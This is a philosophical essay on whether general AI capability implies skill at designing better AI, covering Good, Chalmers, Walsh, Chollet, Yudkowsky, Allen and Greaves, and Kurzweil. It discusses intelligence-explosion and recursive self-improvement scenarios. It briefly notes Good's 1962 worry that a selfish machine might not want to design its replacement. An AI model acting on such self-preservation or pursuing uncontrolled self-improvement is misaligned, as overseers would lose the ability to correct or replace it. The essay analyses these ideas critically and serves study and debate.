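# Does general capability bring skill at improving one's own design?

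## The assumption in dispute and what AI design work consists of

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical chain of events in which people build an AI system that is better than they are at building AI systems, that system builds a better one, and so on until machines are far more intelligent than any human. The idea dates from the 1960s. The first system has to be good at designing AI, and the usual argument assumes that it will be because it is good at intellectual work in general.

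General capability means how well a system does across many kinds of intellectual task, and researchers often summarize it in one score built from many tests. A system could score highly and still be mediocre at designing AI, much as a chess champion may not know how to write a chess program. In that case, machines could outperform doctors and mathematicians while AI research continued at roughly the pace of human researchers. If skill at AI design instead rises with general capability, each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, though it is unclear by how much.

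### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its classic form. It has four steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. The design of machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
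4. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

The dispute is about step 2. Everyone agrees that designing machines is intellectual work, and Good defines his machine as better than us at *all* intellectual work, so it is better at design by definition. A real system might beat every human at most things and still lag at AI design. It would then not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, and his argument would not apply to it. So the practical question is whether the systems people build get better at design as they get better in general. Step 4 has a smaller gap, because "better machines" there has to mean machines that are better at designing machines, not just better at chemistry or chess.

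An earlier version of the argument is more careful on this point. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton. People would then educate it, explain to it how it was itself built, and set it to designing a successor that was bigger and much cheaper to run. Here the skill at design comes partly from instruction in a specific subject. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he bet against it. (He also guessed that all this would happen in 1978.)

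### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises, which makes it much easier to see where it could fail. He defines AI as artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as far beyond that, say as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Chalmers argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, lack of motivation or deliberate ban stops capable systems from using their capacities.

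The move from AI+ to AI++ carries Good's reasoning, and it needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In notation a little simpler than his, let I(x) be the intelligence of system x, and let D(x) be the intelligence of the best system that x can design. The thesis is then that whenever a is more intelligent than b,

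D(a) / D(b) ≥ I(a) / I(b).

Call humans AI₀ and the first system they build that surpasses them AI₁. Let δ be the ratio I(AI₁) / I(AI₀), which is greater than 1. Humans built AI₁, so D(AI₀) is at least I(AI₁). By the thesis, D(AI₁) is at least δ times D(AI₀), and hence at least δ times I(AI₁). So AI₁ can design a system AI₂ that is at least δ times as intelligent as itself. The same reasoning applies to each later system, so by induction AIₙ is at least δⁿ times as intelligent as humans.

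If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the eighth has more than double human intelligence and the 49th has more than a hundred times as much. But if returns diminish in the way Chalmers describes, with a 10% gain followed by 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. Both series begin with the same 10% gain, so we cannot determine which one we are in from a single case of an AI designing a better AI.

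Chalmers calls the thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument and names three ways it might fail: intelligence might have an upper limit, returns might diminish, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. He finds it unlikely that evolution has recently reached such a limit. Against diminishing returns, he points out that the modest difference between Alan Turing and an average human was the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance".

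Chalmers replies least fully to the possibility that greater intelligence does not bring greater design skill, although this obstacle matters most here. When he returns to the obstacles later in the paper, he discusses limits, diminishing returns and whether humans are clever enough to start the process, but he does not address this possibility separately. The Turing example doesn't really settle the matter. It compares people who differ in design capacity and notes how much their designs differ, but the dispute is over whether Turing's design capacity came from his general intelligence. Chalmers does concede that the thesis raises "nontrivial issues", and in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) he expressed mild disappointment that none of the paper's commentators had focused on it.

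"Proportionate" is also meaningful only if intelligence has a sensible unit, and Chalmers admits that an argument that works on one scale will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic scale. Test scores don't provide such a unit, since a model that goes from 40% to 44% on an exam has not become 10% more intelligent in any sense that fits the inequality above.

Chalmers avoids some of this by dropping intelligence from the argument. The induction needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, since better programmers might build systems that program better still. If that capacity goes along with others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, those would increase rapidly with it. He also notes that the loop could in principle start from a system well below human level overall, as long as it was good enough at design, though he doubts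 that such systems are easy to come by. So if general capability turned out not to bring design skill, that would remove Good's reason for expecting an explosion, but a narrow system with the right skill might still start one.

Two later objections challenge the link between capability and design. Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, distinguishes the ability to do a task from the ability to improve at it. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argue that cognition gets harder to understand the more deeply one studies it, which they call the complexity brake.

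### What there is to improve in a language model

Good and Chalmers wrote about hypothetical machines. The question now mostly concerns language models, so it helps to know what designing a better one involves.

A language model is a neural network: a very large set of numbers, the weights, that turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. Nobody writes the weights by hand. A training program shows the network a stretch of text, checks its prediction against the real continuation, nudges the weights to make the error smaller, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Designing a better model therefore means making better choices about the process that produces the weights. The work falls roughly into six parts:

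- The data. Engineers choose which text and code to train on, filter out junk and duplicates, and write or generate practice problems.
- The architecture, which is the network's wiring: how many layers it has, how they connect, and how information from earlier in a text reaches later parts.
- The training algorithm, the rule for adjusting the weights. Later stages usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever earned a reward.
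- The training code, which runs all this across thousands of chips. Faster code changes nothing about what the network learns from a given run, but it makes the run cheaper, so the same budget buys a larger one.
- Evaluation: deciding what "better" means and building tests for it.
- The choice of experiments. Computing power is limited, so researchers try ideas on small models and bet on which ones will still work at full size.

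*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, gives a similar list of what drives progress: more and better data, better training algorithms, more reinforcement learning, and bigger models. It adds that people outside the leading companies poorly understand how each of these produces new capabilities, which makes it harder to judge how much an AI contributes.

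Little of this work requires knowing how the finished network works inside. An engineer can raise a language model's test scores by training it on better data without knowing what changed in the network. Good, by contrast, believed that designing an ultraintelligent machine required understanding more about the human brain, human thought, or both.

### What exactly changes

"The AI improved itself" can describe three quite different events.

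An AI might change its scaffold, which is the program around the model that supplies its instructions and tools, keeps its notes and controls what happens next. Because a scaffold is code, a model can rewrite it in minutes and undo any change that fails. The weights stay the same, which presumably limits how much the AI can improve this way.

An AI might instead help to train a successor. It could clean data, speed up the training code or propose a new algorithm, and the result would be a different model with new weights. Good and Chalmers had this process in mind, in which each machine creates the next. Training a successor is slow and expensive, and it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed, since people and older software also did some of the work.

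The remaining possibility is that an AI changes its own weights. It can generate training examples and continue its own training on them or, more ambitiously, work out what particular weights do and edit them. Editing would require interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a trained network compute. A model has no ready-made description of how it works, so when it writes training code, it relies on what it has learned about machine learning from papers and programs, much as a human engineer does.

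Good had already distinguished replacement from self-modification in 1962. He worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

### Benchmarks, agents and open-ended work

Most evidence on these matters comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let people compare different systems on the same problems. Older benchmarks mostly contained questions with known answers. Testing research work requires a research agent, which is a language model plus a scaffold that lets it act over many steps. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. Over hours, this can add up to planning an experiment, coding it, running it and fixing what broke.

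Benchmarks suit well-specified tasks, where someone has already set the goal and a program can score the result. "Make this training script reach the same accuracy in less time" is one such task. "Find out why the model does badly on long documents, and whether that is worth fixing" is open-ended, because somebody has to choose the question, decide what evidence would settle it and know when to give up. These skills make up research judgement. Some parts of AI design can be scored automatically, most obviously training code, but choosing experiments is mostly a matter of judgement, so a high score on those parts is weak evidence of skill at choosing experiments.

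Companies currently divide the work in roughly this way. According to the *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### Three claims that people run together

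*Capable systems can do AI research.* Examples are enough to establish this, and there are plenty. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes AI systems as increasingly integral parts of the research pipeline at leading AI companies. The claim is no longer very controversial for well-specified work.

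In practice, Good's step 2 depends on the claim that *AI systems can do AI research as well as they do other work*. Examples cannot establish this. Testing it requires comparing how the same system ranks against human professionals in AI design and in other fields, and checking whether models with higher general scores also do better at design. AI design might suit language models unusually well, because so much of it is code that a computer can check, or it might suit them badly, if the hard part is judgement. A company that wants help with AI research can also train its model on exactly that, and good results would then show that the skill can be taught, not that it comes with general capability.

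*Their improvements build on each other.* Suppose a model finds a way to cut training costs by 10%. If the company keeps the savings, the gain happens once. It compounds only if the company spends the savings on a successor, the successor is better at finding the next improvement, and that improvement isn't so much harder to find that the advantage disappears. This is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, a loop in which an AI improves AI systems and the improved systems make the next improvement. AISI uses the term only for the fully automated case, with no human intervention, and says the speed and extent of automation are uncertain. Evidence for compounding has to come from a sequence of improvements and include how much research effort each one took.

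Toner and colleagues note that some observers already see the use of AI in company research as a sign that full automation is coming. Those observers may be right, but they are inferring one of the claims with the least evidence from the claim with the most.

Even compounding improvement would not by itself amount to an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad stresses how much sustained growth an explosion would require. At 2% growth a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years.

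## Toby Walsh's objection: doing a task and improving the ability to do it

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, presented *The Singularity May Never Be Near* at a workshop in 2016 and published a magazine version in 2017. He offers six arguments against runaway growth in machine intelligence. Walsh thinks machines will overtake people, which in 2016 he expected within 30 or 40 years, but he doubts that this would set off an intelligence explosion. He considers the meta-intelligence objection one of the strongest reasons for doubt.

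The objection is that people who expect an explosion confuse two abilities, doing a task and getting better at doing it. In steps, Walsh argues roughly as follows:

1. An intelligence explosion requires machines that can improve their own intelligence. For a machine that learns, this means improving the learning algorithm that produced it.
2. Doing a task well is a different ability from improving one's ability to do it.
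3. We have no reason to expect that a machine that does tasks well can also improve the algorithm by which it learned them.
4. So the arrival of machines that match or beat people at many tasks is no reason to expect an explosion.

Step 2 is hard to deny, but it gives the objection little support on its own. Reading and writing are also different abilities, yet people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. The objection depends mainly on step 3, which Walsh supports with three observations: the performance of learning algorithms levels off, better speech and image recognition did not improve deep learning itself, and people find it easier to learn a task than to learn how to learn.

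### The sentence Walsh attacks

Chalmers wrote in a 2010 paper that if people produce a human-level AI by machine learning, then soon afterwards "we will be able to improve the learning algorithm", which would lead to AI+, a machine more intelligent than any human. Walsh asks why that should be likely, since progress in learning algorithms has been neither especially fast nor easy.

In context, "we" means human engineers. Chalmers is arguing only for the step from AI to AI+, because he thinks AI will probably come from an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since having better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Chalmers thinks machine learning is extendible. The sentence doesn't require an AI to improve itself, and by "soon after" he means within decades, so it is compatible with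 slow and difficult progress. He later corrected another critic who had applied extendible methods to the step from AI+ to AI++. In his 2012 reply, he said that a small, finite amount of extendibility is enough for his purposes.

The objection is stronger against the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers needs for the later step, where machines do the designing. He assumes that more intelligent machines are proportionately better designers.

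"Improving one's ability" can also mean several things. A program can get better at a task by practicing it. It can learn to learn, so that the next task takes less practice. Or someone can redesign the learner by changing its algorithm, data or network. Good's argument needs only redesign. A machine can design a better successor without becoming a quicker learner, just as an engineer can build a better network without becoming a quicker learner herself. Walsh's three observations don't all concern redesign, which affects how much each one supports step 3.

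### Learning algorithms top out

Walsh points out that machine learning algorithms often reach some level on a task and then stop improving. Past a certain point, neither feature engineering (choosing by hand which properties of the data the program sees) nor parameter tuning (adjusting the algorithm's settings) seems to help.

One possible cause is that the task leaves no room for improvement. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives the example of checkers in a passage from his earlier work, which he quotes in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a direct reply to Walsh. He points out that researchers have completely solved the game, so no player, however intelligent, can improve on the best known play. A program that stops improving once it plays perfectly is therefore not defective.

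The other possible cause is that the method has reached its limit while the task still has room for improvement. A new method can then go further. In the best example, from his own paper, Walsh reports that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, dramatically improved speech recognition, computer vision and language processing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of very capable AI, describes another example, the game of Go, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The program AlphaGo started from a large stock of recorded human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero, which had a much simpler design and used no human games, played against itself for three days and reached a level far beyond any human.

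So Walsh has evidence that tuning an algorithm has limits, but not that redesigning one does. His observation does leave open who can do the redesigning. People designed AlphaGo Zero, and Yudkowsky himself says that the rapid gain in Go involved nothing he would remotely consider a seed AI, his name for a first AI that goes on to design better ones. (Whether each redesign yields less than the one before is the subject of another of Walsh's arguments, in which every gain is half the last.)

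### Better speech recognition did not improve deep learning

By 2016 neural networks had become much better at recognizing speech and identifying objects, but none of this skill had gone into improving deep learning itself. People had worked out every improvement to the algorithms by thinking hard about them. Walsh repeated the point in a later book, *2062: The World That AI Made*. In the extract that Scroll.in published, he says that Deep Speech 2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu, learned to transcribe Mandarin better than humans do, but would take just as long to learn Mandarin now as it did originally.

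This is true, but Deep Speech 2 is a strange system to test the idea on. It turns sound into text and can't propose a new training algorithm however well it transcribes, so its failure to propose one is almost no evidence about systems that can write programs and reason about them. The assumption in dispute is about general capability, and Deep Speech 2 has hardly any. The example does count against the cruder inference that an intelligence explosion is near because a machine is superhuman at something.

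Walsh also considers feedback only through the fundamental learning algorithm. Yet he attributes the recent gains in deep learning largely to bigger data sets and deeper networks, which need more processing power. If so, an AI could contribute to better AI without changing the algorithm. For instance, a good speech recognizer could turn recordings into text for training another model. That wouldn't make the recognizer a better designer, and people would still have to decide to use it this way, so the example doesn't support the proportionality thesis. It does show how getting better at a task could contribute to AI progress.

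Language models are a fairer test, because training code is text and they can write it. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that by May 2026 new coding models could debug themselves and optimize their architectures, with humans still involved. The explainer *RSI Is the New AGI* cites a figure from the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before Anthropic released its coding tool in preview. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation organization METR that AI assistance accounts for most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, though METR attaches substantial uncertainty to it.

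Walsh's statement that deep learning algorithms "have not improved themselves" was fair in 2016 but is much harder to defend now. His objection could still hold, since companies train their models heavily on programming and the skill may come from that training. The share of code that a model writes also doesn't measure how much better the next model will be.

### People and the Flynn effect

Walsh's remaining support comes from humans, the most intelligent systems we know. People find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general. Walsh cites the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ test performance over the past century, which is hidden because test designers keep resetting the average to 100. He argues that this rise has been slow, and that improving your own IQ is about as slow and painful today as it was a hundred years ago. He suggests that electronic brains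 may struggle in the same way.

Chalmers puts the effect at three IQ points per decade. That is 30 points in a century, or two standard deviations on the usual scale. If the scores are comparable, an average person today would outscore roughly 98% of people from a century ago. This is slow compared with an intelligence explosion, but not negligible. Chalmers estimates that the same rate would add about 90 points in 300 years, which he thinks might reach AI+ but not AI++.

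But the Flynn effect isn't an example of minds improving themselves, or of trying and failing to. In the extract from *2062*, Walsh notes that explanations of it have focused on nutrition, healthcare and access to school. Better-fed children with more schooling do better on tests, which has little to do with whether intelligent beings can redesign intelligence. People can't redesign their own brains much anyway. They can't add a few billion neurons, or try a change and undo it if it goes badly. Yampolskiy counts it among an AI's advantages that people can copy it and quickly modify its code.

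Walsh's account of human learning isn't entirely consistent either. The book contrasts Deep Speech 2 with humans, "who get to be better learners as they learn new tasks", whereas the paper stresses how hard people find it to become better learners. Both claims could hold if a person's learning skills improve with experience while the general ability of the population barely changes. But in that case humans have an ability that Deep Speech 2 lacks, and a future machine might have it too.

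In the 2016 version, Walsh also claims that we use only a fraction of our brains' capabilities and struggle to change this. Taken literally, this is a popular myth, though he may have meant something looser. The magazine version drops the claim, but both versions end the argument by suggesting that electronic brains might never get beyond "a fraction of their fundamental capabilities". Without the earlier claim, the basis for that fraction is unclear in the magazine version.

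A better human comparison comes from a teacher in the audience at Chalmers's talk in Berkeley. A superteacher would surpass every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Teaching teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Almost nobody would believe this. Chalmers thinks a proportionality thesis probably fails for teaching. A teacher who is 10% better than another won't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the limits of the human brain would eventually cap the gains.

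Unlike the Flynn effect, this example concerns the right ability, since the question is whether someone who is better at an activity also produces better performers of it. It also has the same form as Good's argument, so anyone who accepts Good's has to say what is different about AI. The obvious difference is that a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has, whereas an AI designer can build a bigger network or train it differently. I find this answer plausible, but it depends on facts about AI engineering and doesn't follow from the definition of intelligence.

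### Yampolskiy's reply

Yampolskiy answers the meta-intelligence objection by arguing that a superintelligent system is by definition better than humans in all domains, including AI research, so it could potentially improve its successors up to the limits set by theory and physics. But he concedes that whether anyone can improve intelligence in this way "remains a speculation", and says this is probably the strongest of Walsh's objections for that reason.

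The reply does establish that anyone who grants that a machine is better than people at everything must also grant that it is better at AI research. This is Good's second step, and it is true for the same reason.

Like Good's definition, this definition of superintelligence leaves out a machine that is strong in most domains but mediocre at AI research, which is exactly the machine Walsh's objection describes. How long that gap lasted would depend on how hard it was to bring the machine's design skill up to the level of its other skills, and we can't learn that from the definition.

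*Strokovnjak za umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice, reports Walsh's more recent view that superintelligence is probably still quite far off. His reason is that being very good at specific tasks isn't the same as being more intelligent than people in every area. If he is right, the machines that matter for now are those that are very good at some tasks but not others.

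Even a machine that is better than humans at everything, including AI research, could be unable to produce a successor much better than itself, just as the fastest sprinter alive can't run 100 meters in five seconds. Yampolskiy's concession concerns this possibility. In the extract from *2062*, Walsh makes a similar point, saying that people might build a machine smarter than themselves but that this machine might not be able to improve on itself.

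### Chollet and Yudkowsky on the lone designer

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, disputed the link between intelligence and design on different grounds in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", which Yudkowsky quotes at length in his reply. Chollet argues that no individual human can design an intelligence greater than their own. Superhuman AI, if it comes, will be the work of civilization, meaning billions of brains over thousives of years together with books, mathematics, computers and the internet. In his view, a superhuman AI would also be unable to design its own superior. It would contribute to civilization, which would go on improving AI as it does already.

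Walsh distinguishes between two abilities of one system, doing a task and improving its ability to do that task. Chollet claims that no single mind has the ability to design better minds, so a machine that surpasses one person hasn't surpassed the people who together design AI.

This is a problem for the start of Chalmers's induction, which needs a designer, AI₀, that builds a machine, AI₁, more intelligent than itself. If AI₀ is one person, AI₁ may well be more intelligent, but no single person built it. If AI₀ is civilization, it did build AI₁, but a machine more intelligent than any individual isn't necessarily more intelligent than civilization. Either way, the induction lacks a first step until machines surpass the combined people and tools used to design AI.

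Yudkowsky replies that Chollet has to assume, as a general rule, that no single agent will get much further on a problem than a civilization that has put a lot of effort into it. He thinks this is obviously false. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, is one counterexample. Another is AlphaGo Zero, which took three days to surpass everything human players had learned about Go. Anyone who still believes the premise holds for designing AI has to explain how that problem differs from chess.

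Yudkowsky also argues that people combine inefficiently. Kasparov once won a game against thousands of people who coordinated through an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky's explanation is that speech is a slow connection between brains, so a thousand people thinking together fall far short of one brain a thousand times the size. A machine with a faster link between its parts might do the work of many people with much less than their total brainpower.

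Yudkowsky answers Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design with a thought experiment. He imagines AI researchers who can think a thousand times faster and have computers to work with, but can't run new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that progress might speed up only 50-fold, because the researchers would still be waiting for computers, but that is far from no effect. He also guesses that computer processors a thousand times faster would speed up today's research at most fivefold.

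Both factors are guesses, and the computing needed for large experiments has become a bigger part of AI research since 2017. The chess and Go examples refute the general premise. But these games have fixed rules, a clear winner and practice games that a computer can run in huge numbers, and much of AI design has none of these. That could reasonably be the difference Yudkowsky asks for. Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero also support Walsh's distinction, because they surpassed humans at a game but couldn't have helped design a better game program.

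Another weakness in Chollet's point is that an AI need not work alone. Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with parts of Chollet's essay but observes that a simulated population of average humans would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. He also thinks science accelerates because its results help produce more results, as when quantum physics helps to build computers that then help physicists. If designing AI takes a civilization, a company with enough chips could run something like one. That civilization would not be very varied, though, because copies of a model share its weaknesses, including any poor research judgement.

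### What the objection predicts

Walsh claims only that we have no reason to expect skill at tasks to bring skill at improving the ability to do them. No prediction strictly follows from this, because the two skills might go together anyway. To test the objection, we need the stronger claim that they do not go together in the systems people actually build.

If doing a task and improving the ability to do it are separate skills, skill at AI design should lag behind general capability. A model might diagnose patients as well as a senior doctor and review contracts as well as an experienced lawyer, yet choose experiments no better than a first-year student. Comparing the model with human professionals in each field would reveal the gap, and repeating the comparison over several generations of models would show whether it is closing. A lag of six months would hardly delay an intelligence explosion,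 but a lag of thirty years would make Walsh right for most practical purposes.

A company might also close the lag by training its model specifically on AI research. The model would then be skilled at AI research whether or not general capability brings that skill, so an intelligence explosion could be no less likely even if Walsh is right.

The stronger version also implies that a system can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself. Rising scores alone can't show whether it has done both. An agent that adds two points to its score in every round of self-modification goes from 20 to 60 in twenty rounds, even if it is no better at finding improvements than when it started. To test for that, researchers can give the original agent and the improved one the same program to improve and the same budget, then compare the results. If the improved agent does no better, it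 has improved only at the task. Researchers have run experiments close to this on agents that rewrite their own code.

How much we can learn from such an experiment depends on the task. When an agent's job is programming and its scaffold is itself a program, doing the task and improving the agent are nearly the same activity, so even Walsh should expect some carry-over. It would be much stronger evidence against his objection if a model got better at medicine or law, with no extra training in programming or machine learning, and also became better at designing AI.

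## Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

Walsh doubts that skill at tasks carries over into skill at improving AI. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves raised a different doubt, based on how hard intelligence is to understand. Allen co-founded Microsoft and later founded an institute for brain research in Seattle, and Greaves was a computer scientist at Allen's company Vulcan. Their article *The Singularity Isn't Near* appeared in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. Its title refers to *The Singularity Is Near*, a 2005 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects machines to far surpass human intelligence by about 2045.

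Kurzweil bases his forecast on his Law of Accelerating Returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each advance helps to produce the next. Allen and Greaves object that this only extrapolates past trends, which could stop. They also object that faster computers aren't enough, because today's software would only give the same answers sooner, and a singularity would need much more capable software. In extracts quoted in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), they hold that people can't write such software without first understanding the foundations of human cognition, and that science is "just scraping the surface" of that understanding.

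### Why understanding gets harder

The complexity brake is Allen and Greaves's name for a pattern they see across the sciences. The deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories have to become. So progress slows even if researchers work as hard as before.

Allen and Greaves consider the brain an extreme case. A computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors in regular arrays. In a brain, by their account, evolution and the environment have refined every circuit individually, and neuroscientists find more variation the more closely they look. Scientists also have to revise their earlier understanding as they learn more.

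Allen and Greaves argue that even a complete map of the brain's connections wouldn't be enough to simulate it, because one also needs to know what the neurons do and how they work together. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* highlights their example of a bird, in which someone with a full anatomical diagram still doesn't know how the bird flies. According to Innovation Toronto, Allen told Forbes that engineering a brain is like a medieval blacksmith trying to reverse-engineer a jet engine. The blacksmith can take the engine apart, but he lacks the physics and metallurgy to understand the parts.

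The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, thinks the same is true of cancer and macroeconomics as of minds. One of his readers objected that the trend occasionally reverses, since the world was hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. Another answered that Newton revealed complexity nobody had known was there. Both could be right, because Newton made it much easier to predict where a planet will be next year, while physics as a whole grew. Someone who wants to build something usually needs good predictions about it and can do without the rest of physics.

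The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes a passage in which Allen and Greaves limited their claim. They believe that we will one day stop finding new complexity in the brain, because it is a finite set of neurons that obeys physical laws. But they expect the complexity brake to set the pace "for the foreseeable future". They didn't call a singularity impossible, and they predicted that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether one was near.

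Allen and Greaves give little evidence about the pace of progress. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, which breaks their article down premise by premise, comments that the article gives too little support for readers to judge its claims about speed. Allen and Greaves describe neuroscience as irregular, with long stretches of slow laboratory work and unpredictable flashes of insight, but they don't measure how much research each advance takes, so a reader can't tell whether the brake cuts the speed of progress by half or by a factor of a hundred.

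### The brake in AI research

According to AI Impacts, Allen and Greaves describe three ways people could get the software for human-level AI: understanding the brain in detail, finding a way to duplicate brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves think the complexity brake applies even to creating it from scratch, although AI researchers don't have to explain neurons.

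In 2011 Allen and Greaves could point to how narrow AI programs were. An excellent chess program couldn't use its skill to play any other game. The best medical diagnosis programs contained enormous knowledge about the human body, but couldn't work out that a tightrope walker must have a great sense of balance. Allen and Greaves thought that general intelligence would require many more discoveries, including "Nobel-quality theories" and probably research approaches that didn't fit the beliefs of the time at all.

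These examples have aged badly. Any current chatbot can handle the tightrope walker, and its makers got there mostly by training larger networks on more text, without a theory of human cognition. (Geoffrey Hinton did share a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on neural networks, but he had done that work in the 1980s, so the theory was already available when Allen and Greaves wrote.)

Allen and Greaves finish by saying that understanding cognition is a human cognitive activity, whether neuroscientists or AI researchers attempt it, so its pace depends on how brains absorb new information, how creative scientists are in coming up with theories, and how people organize research and spread the results. This follows fairly naturally from the definition of the brake. If every advance demands more specialized knowledge, scientists take longer to learn enough to contribute, know a narrower field when they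 do, and need more colleagues to cover the rest. Another of Kling's readers wanted to call the brake a "coordination" brake, arguing that most remaining problems involve a long string of steps that all have to work before anybody benefits.

But if the brake comes from the limits of human researchers, it might loosen when the researcher is an AI. A language model has read papers from every subfield, and a thousand copies start with the same knowledge, so specialization hinders it much less. The copies would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and reading everything doesn't give a model research judgement. Still, Allen and Greaves mainly give a reason to doubt that people will soon build the first machine that surpasses humans. A critic who wants to show that such a machine would then get stuck needs to identify a brake that affects any researcher, however intelligent.

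### Kurzweil's reply and what it leaves open

Kurzweil (2011) replied in *Kurzweil responds* on October 19, the week after the article came out. He began by complaining that Allen did not seem to have read the book whose title he had paraphrased.

Kurzweil defended the Law of Accelerating Returns by pointing out that many respected laws describe the overall result of unpredictable events. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the behavior of the whole gas is highly predictable, and he thinks the same holds for technology projects. When one technology reaches its limit, as vacuum tubes did, researchers come under pressure to find its replacement. He was defending his trends in computing, but Allen and Greaves were mainly worried about software.

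Kurzweil said it was "simply impossible" for every circuit in the brain to be unique, because the design would then require hundreds of trillions of bytes, and the genome, which contains the design, holds far less. In an earlier Edge essay, *One Half an Argument*, he put the human genome at 800 million bytes, or only 23 million without its redundancies, which is less than Microsoft Word. He estimated that a list of the brain's connections would take up a million times as much space as the genome. Spreading 23 million bytes over 100 trillion connections gives about one bit for every half a million connections, so the genome can't specify them one at a time. Kurzweil concludes that the brain must repeat itself on a massive scale, with around a billion pattern-recognizing mechanisms in the cortex.

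Kurzweil used the pancreas as an example of how repetition helps. An engineer designing an artificial one models how a single islet cell controls insulin, ignores the rest of the cell's chemistry, and extends the model to a large group of cells. Researchers were already testing artificial pancreases that used this approach. Kurzweil admitted that the brain has far more variation than the pancreas, but thought it repeats its functions enough for the same strategy to work.

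The biologist PZ Myers had attacked the genome argument a year earlier, in Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*. He denied that the genome encodes the brain's design at all. In his view, it contains molecular tools and some conditional logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings, and the brain results from a long series of interactions between cells. This is a good reason to doubt that the brain's design can be worked out from the genome, but Kurzweil said he had never proposed doing that. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the brain's innate design contains a lot of repetition.

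The problem with Kurzweil's argument is that a short description can still be hard to find or understand. Even if a million lines of code were enough to specify a brain, someone would have to find the right program among an enormous number of that length. Simple rules can also have consequences that are very hard to work out. In John Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to a few short rules about how many live neighbors they have, yet no general method can determine whether a given starting pattern will eventually die out.

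Kurzweil's limit also covers only the information people are born with. Allen and Greaves had said that the environment shapes brain circuits too, and Kurzweil accepts that experience and learning add significantly to the information in a brain. He replies that the same is true of AI systems. He is right, but this means an AI's makers may also be unable to explain what it has learned. He therefore gives a good reason to think there is less to understand than Allen and Greaves feared, but he doesn't show how quickly anyone will understand it.

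### Copying a brain

Copying a brain might avoid the need to understand it. Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people could scan a brain in enough detail and run the result on a computer. If the pattern of a brain matters and the material doesn't, the copy would think even if nobody knew how. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this argument, writing that a scan would have to capture how the brain works over time as well as its structure. Cannon sees no reason why scanners couldn't get better at capturing both.

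Kurzweil sides with Allen and Greaves here, saying that he had never proposed simulating a brain without understanding how it processes information. Robin Hanson, an economist who expects brain emulations, or "ems", discusses this in Overcoming Bias' *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*. He finds it consistent with Kurzweil's optimism about how quickly we will understand the brain's organization. Hanson expects that understanding to take a long time, so he finds copying the brain more promising. He also thinks a copy would need much less detail than a simulation of the brain's quantum chemistry, since the brain is a robust signal processing system.

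Copying a human brain would produce human-level AI at most. The copy would be no better at designing minds than the original, although it could run faster and people could make many copies. To make a more intelligent mind, somebody would still have to improve the design.

### Can a mind understand itself?

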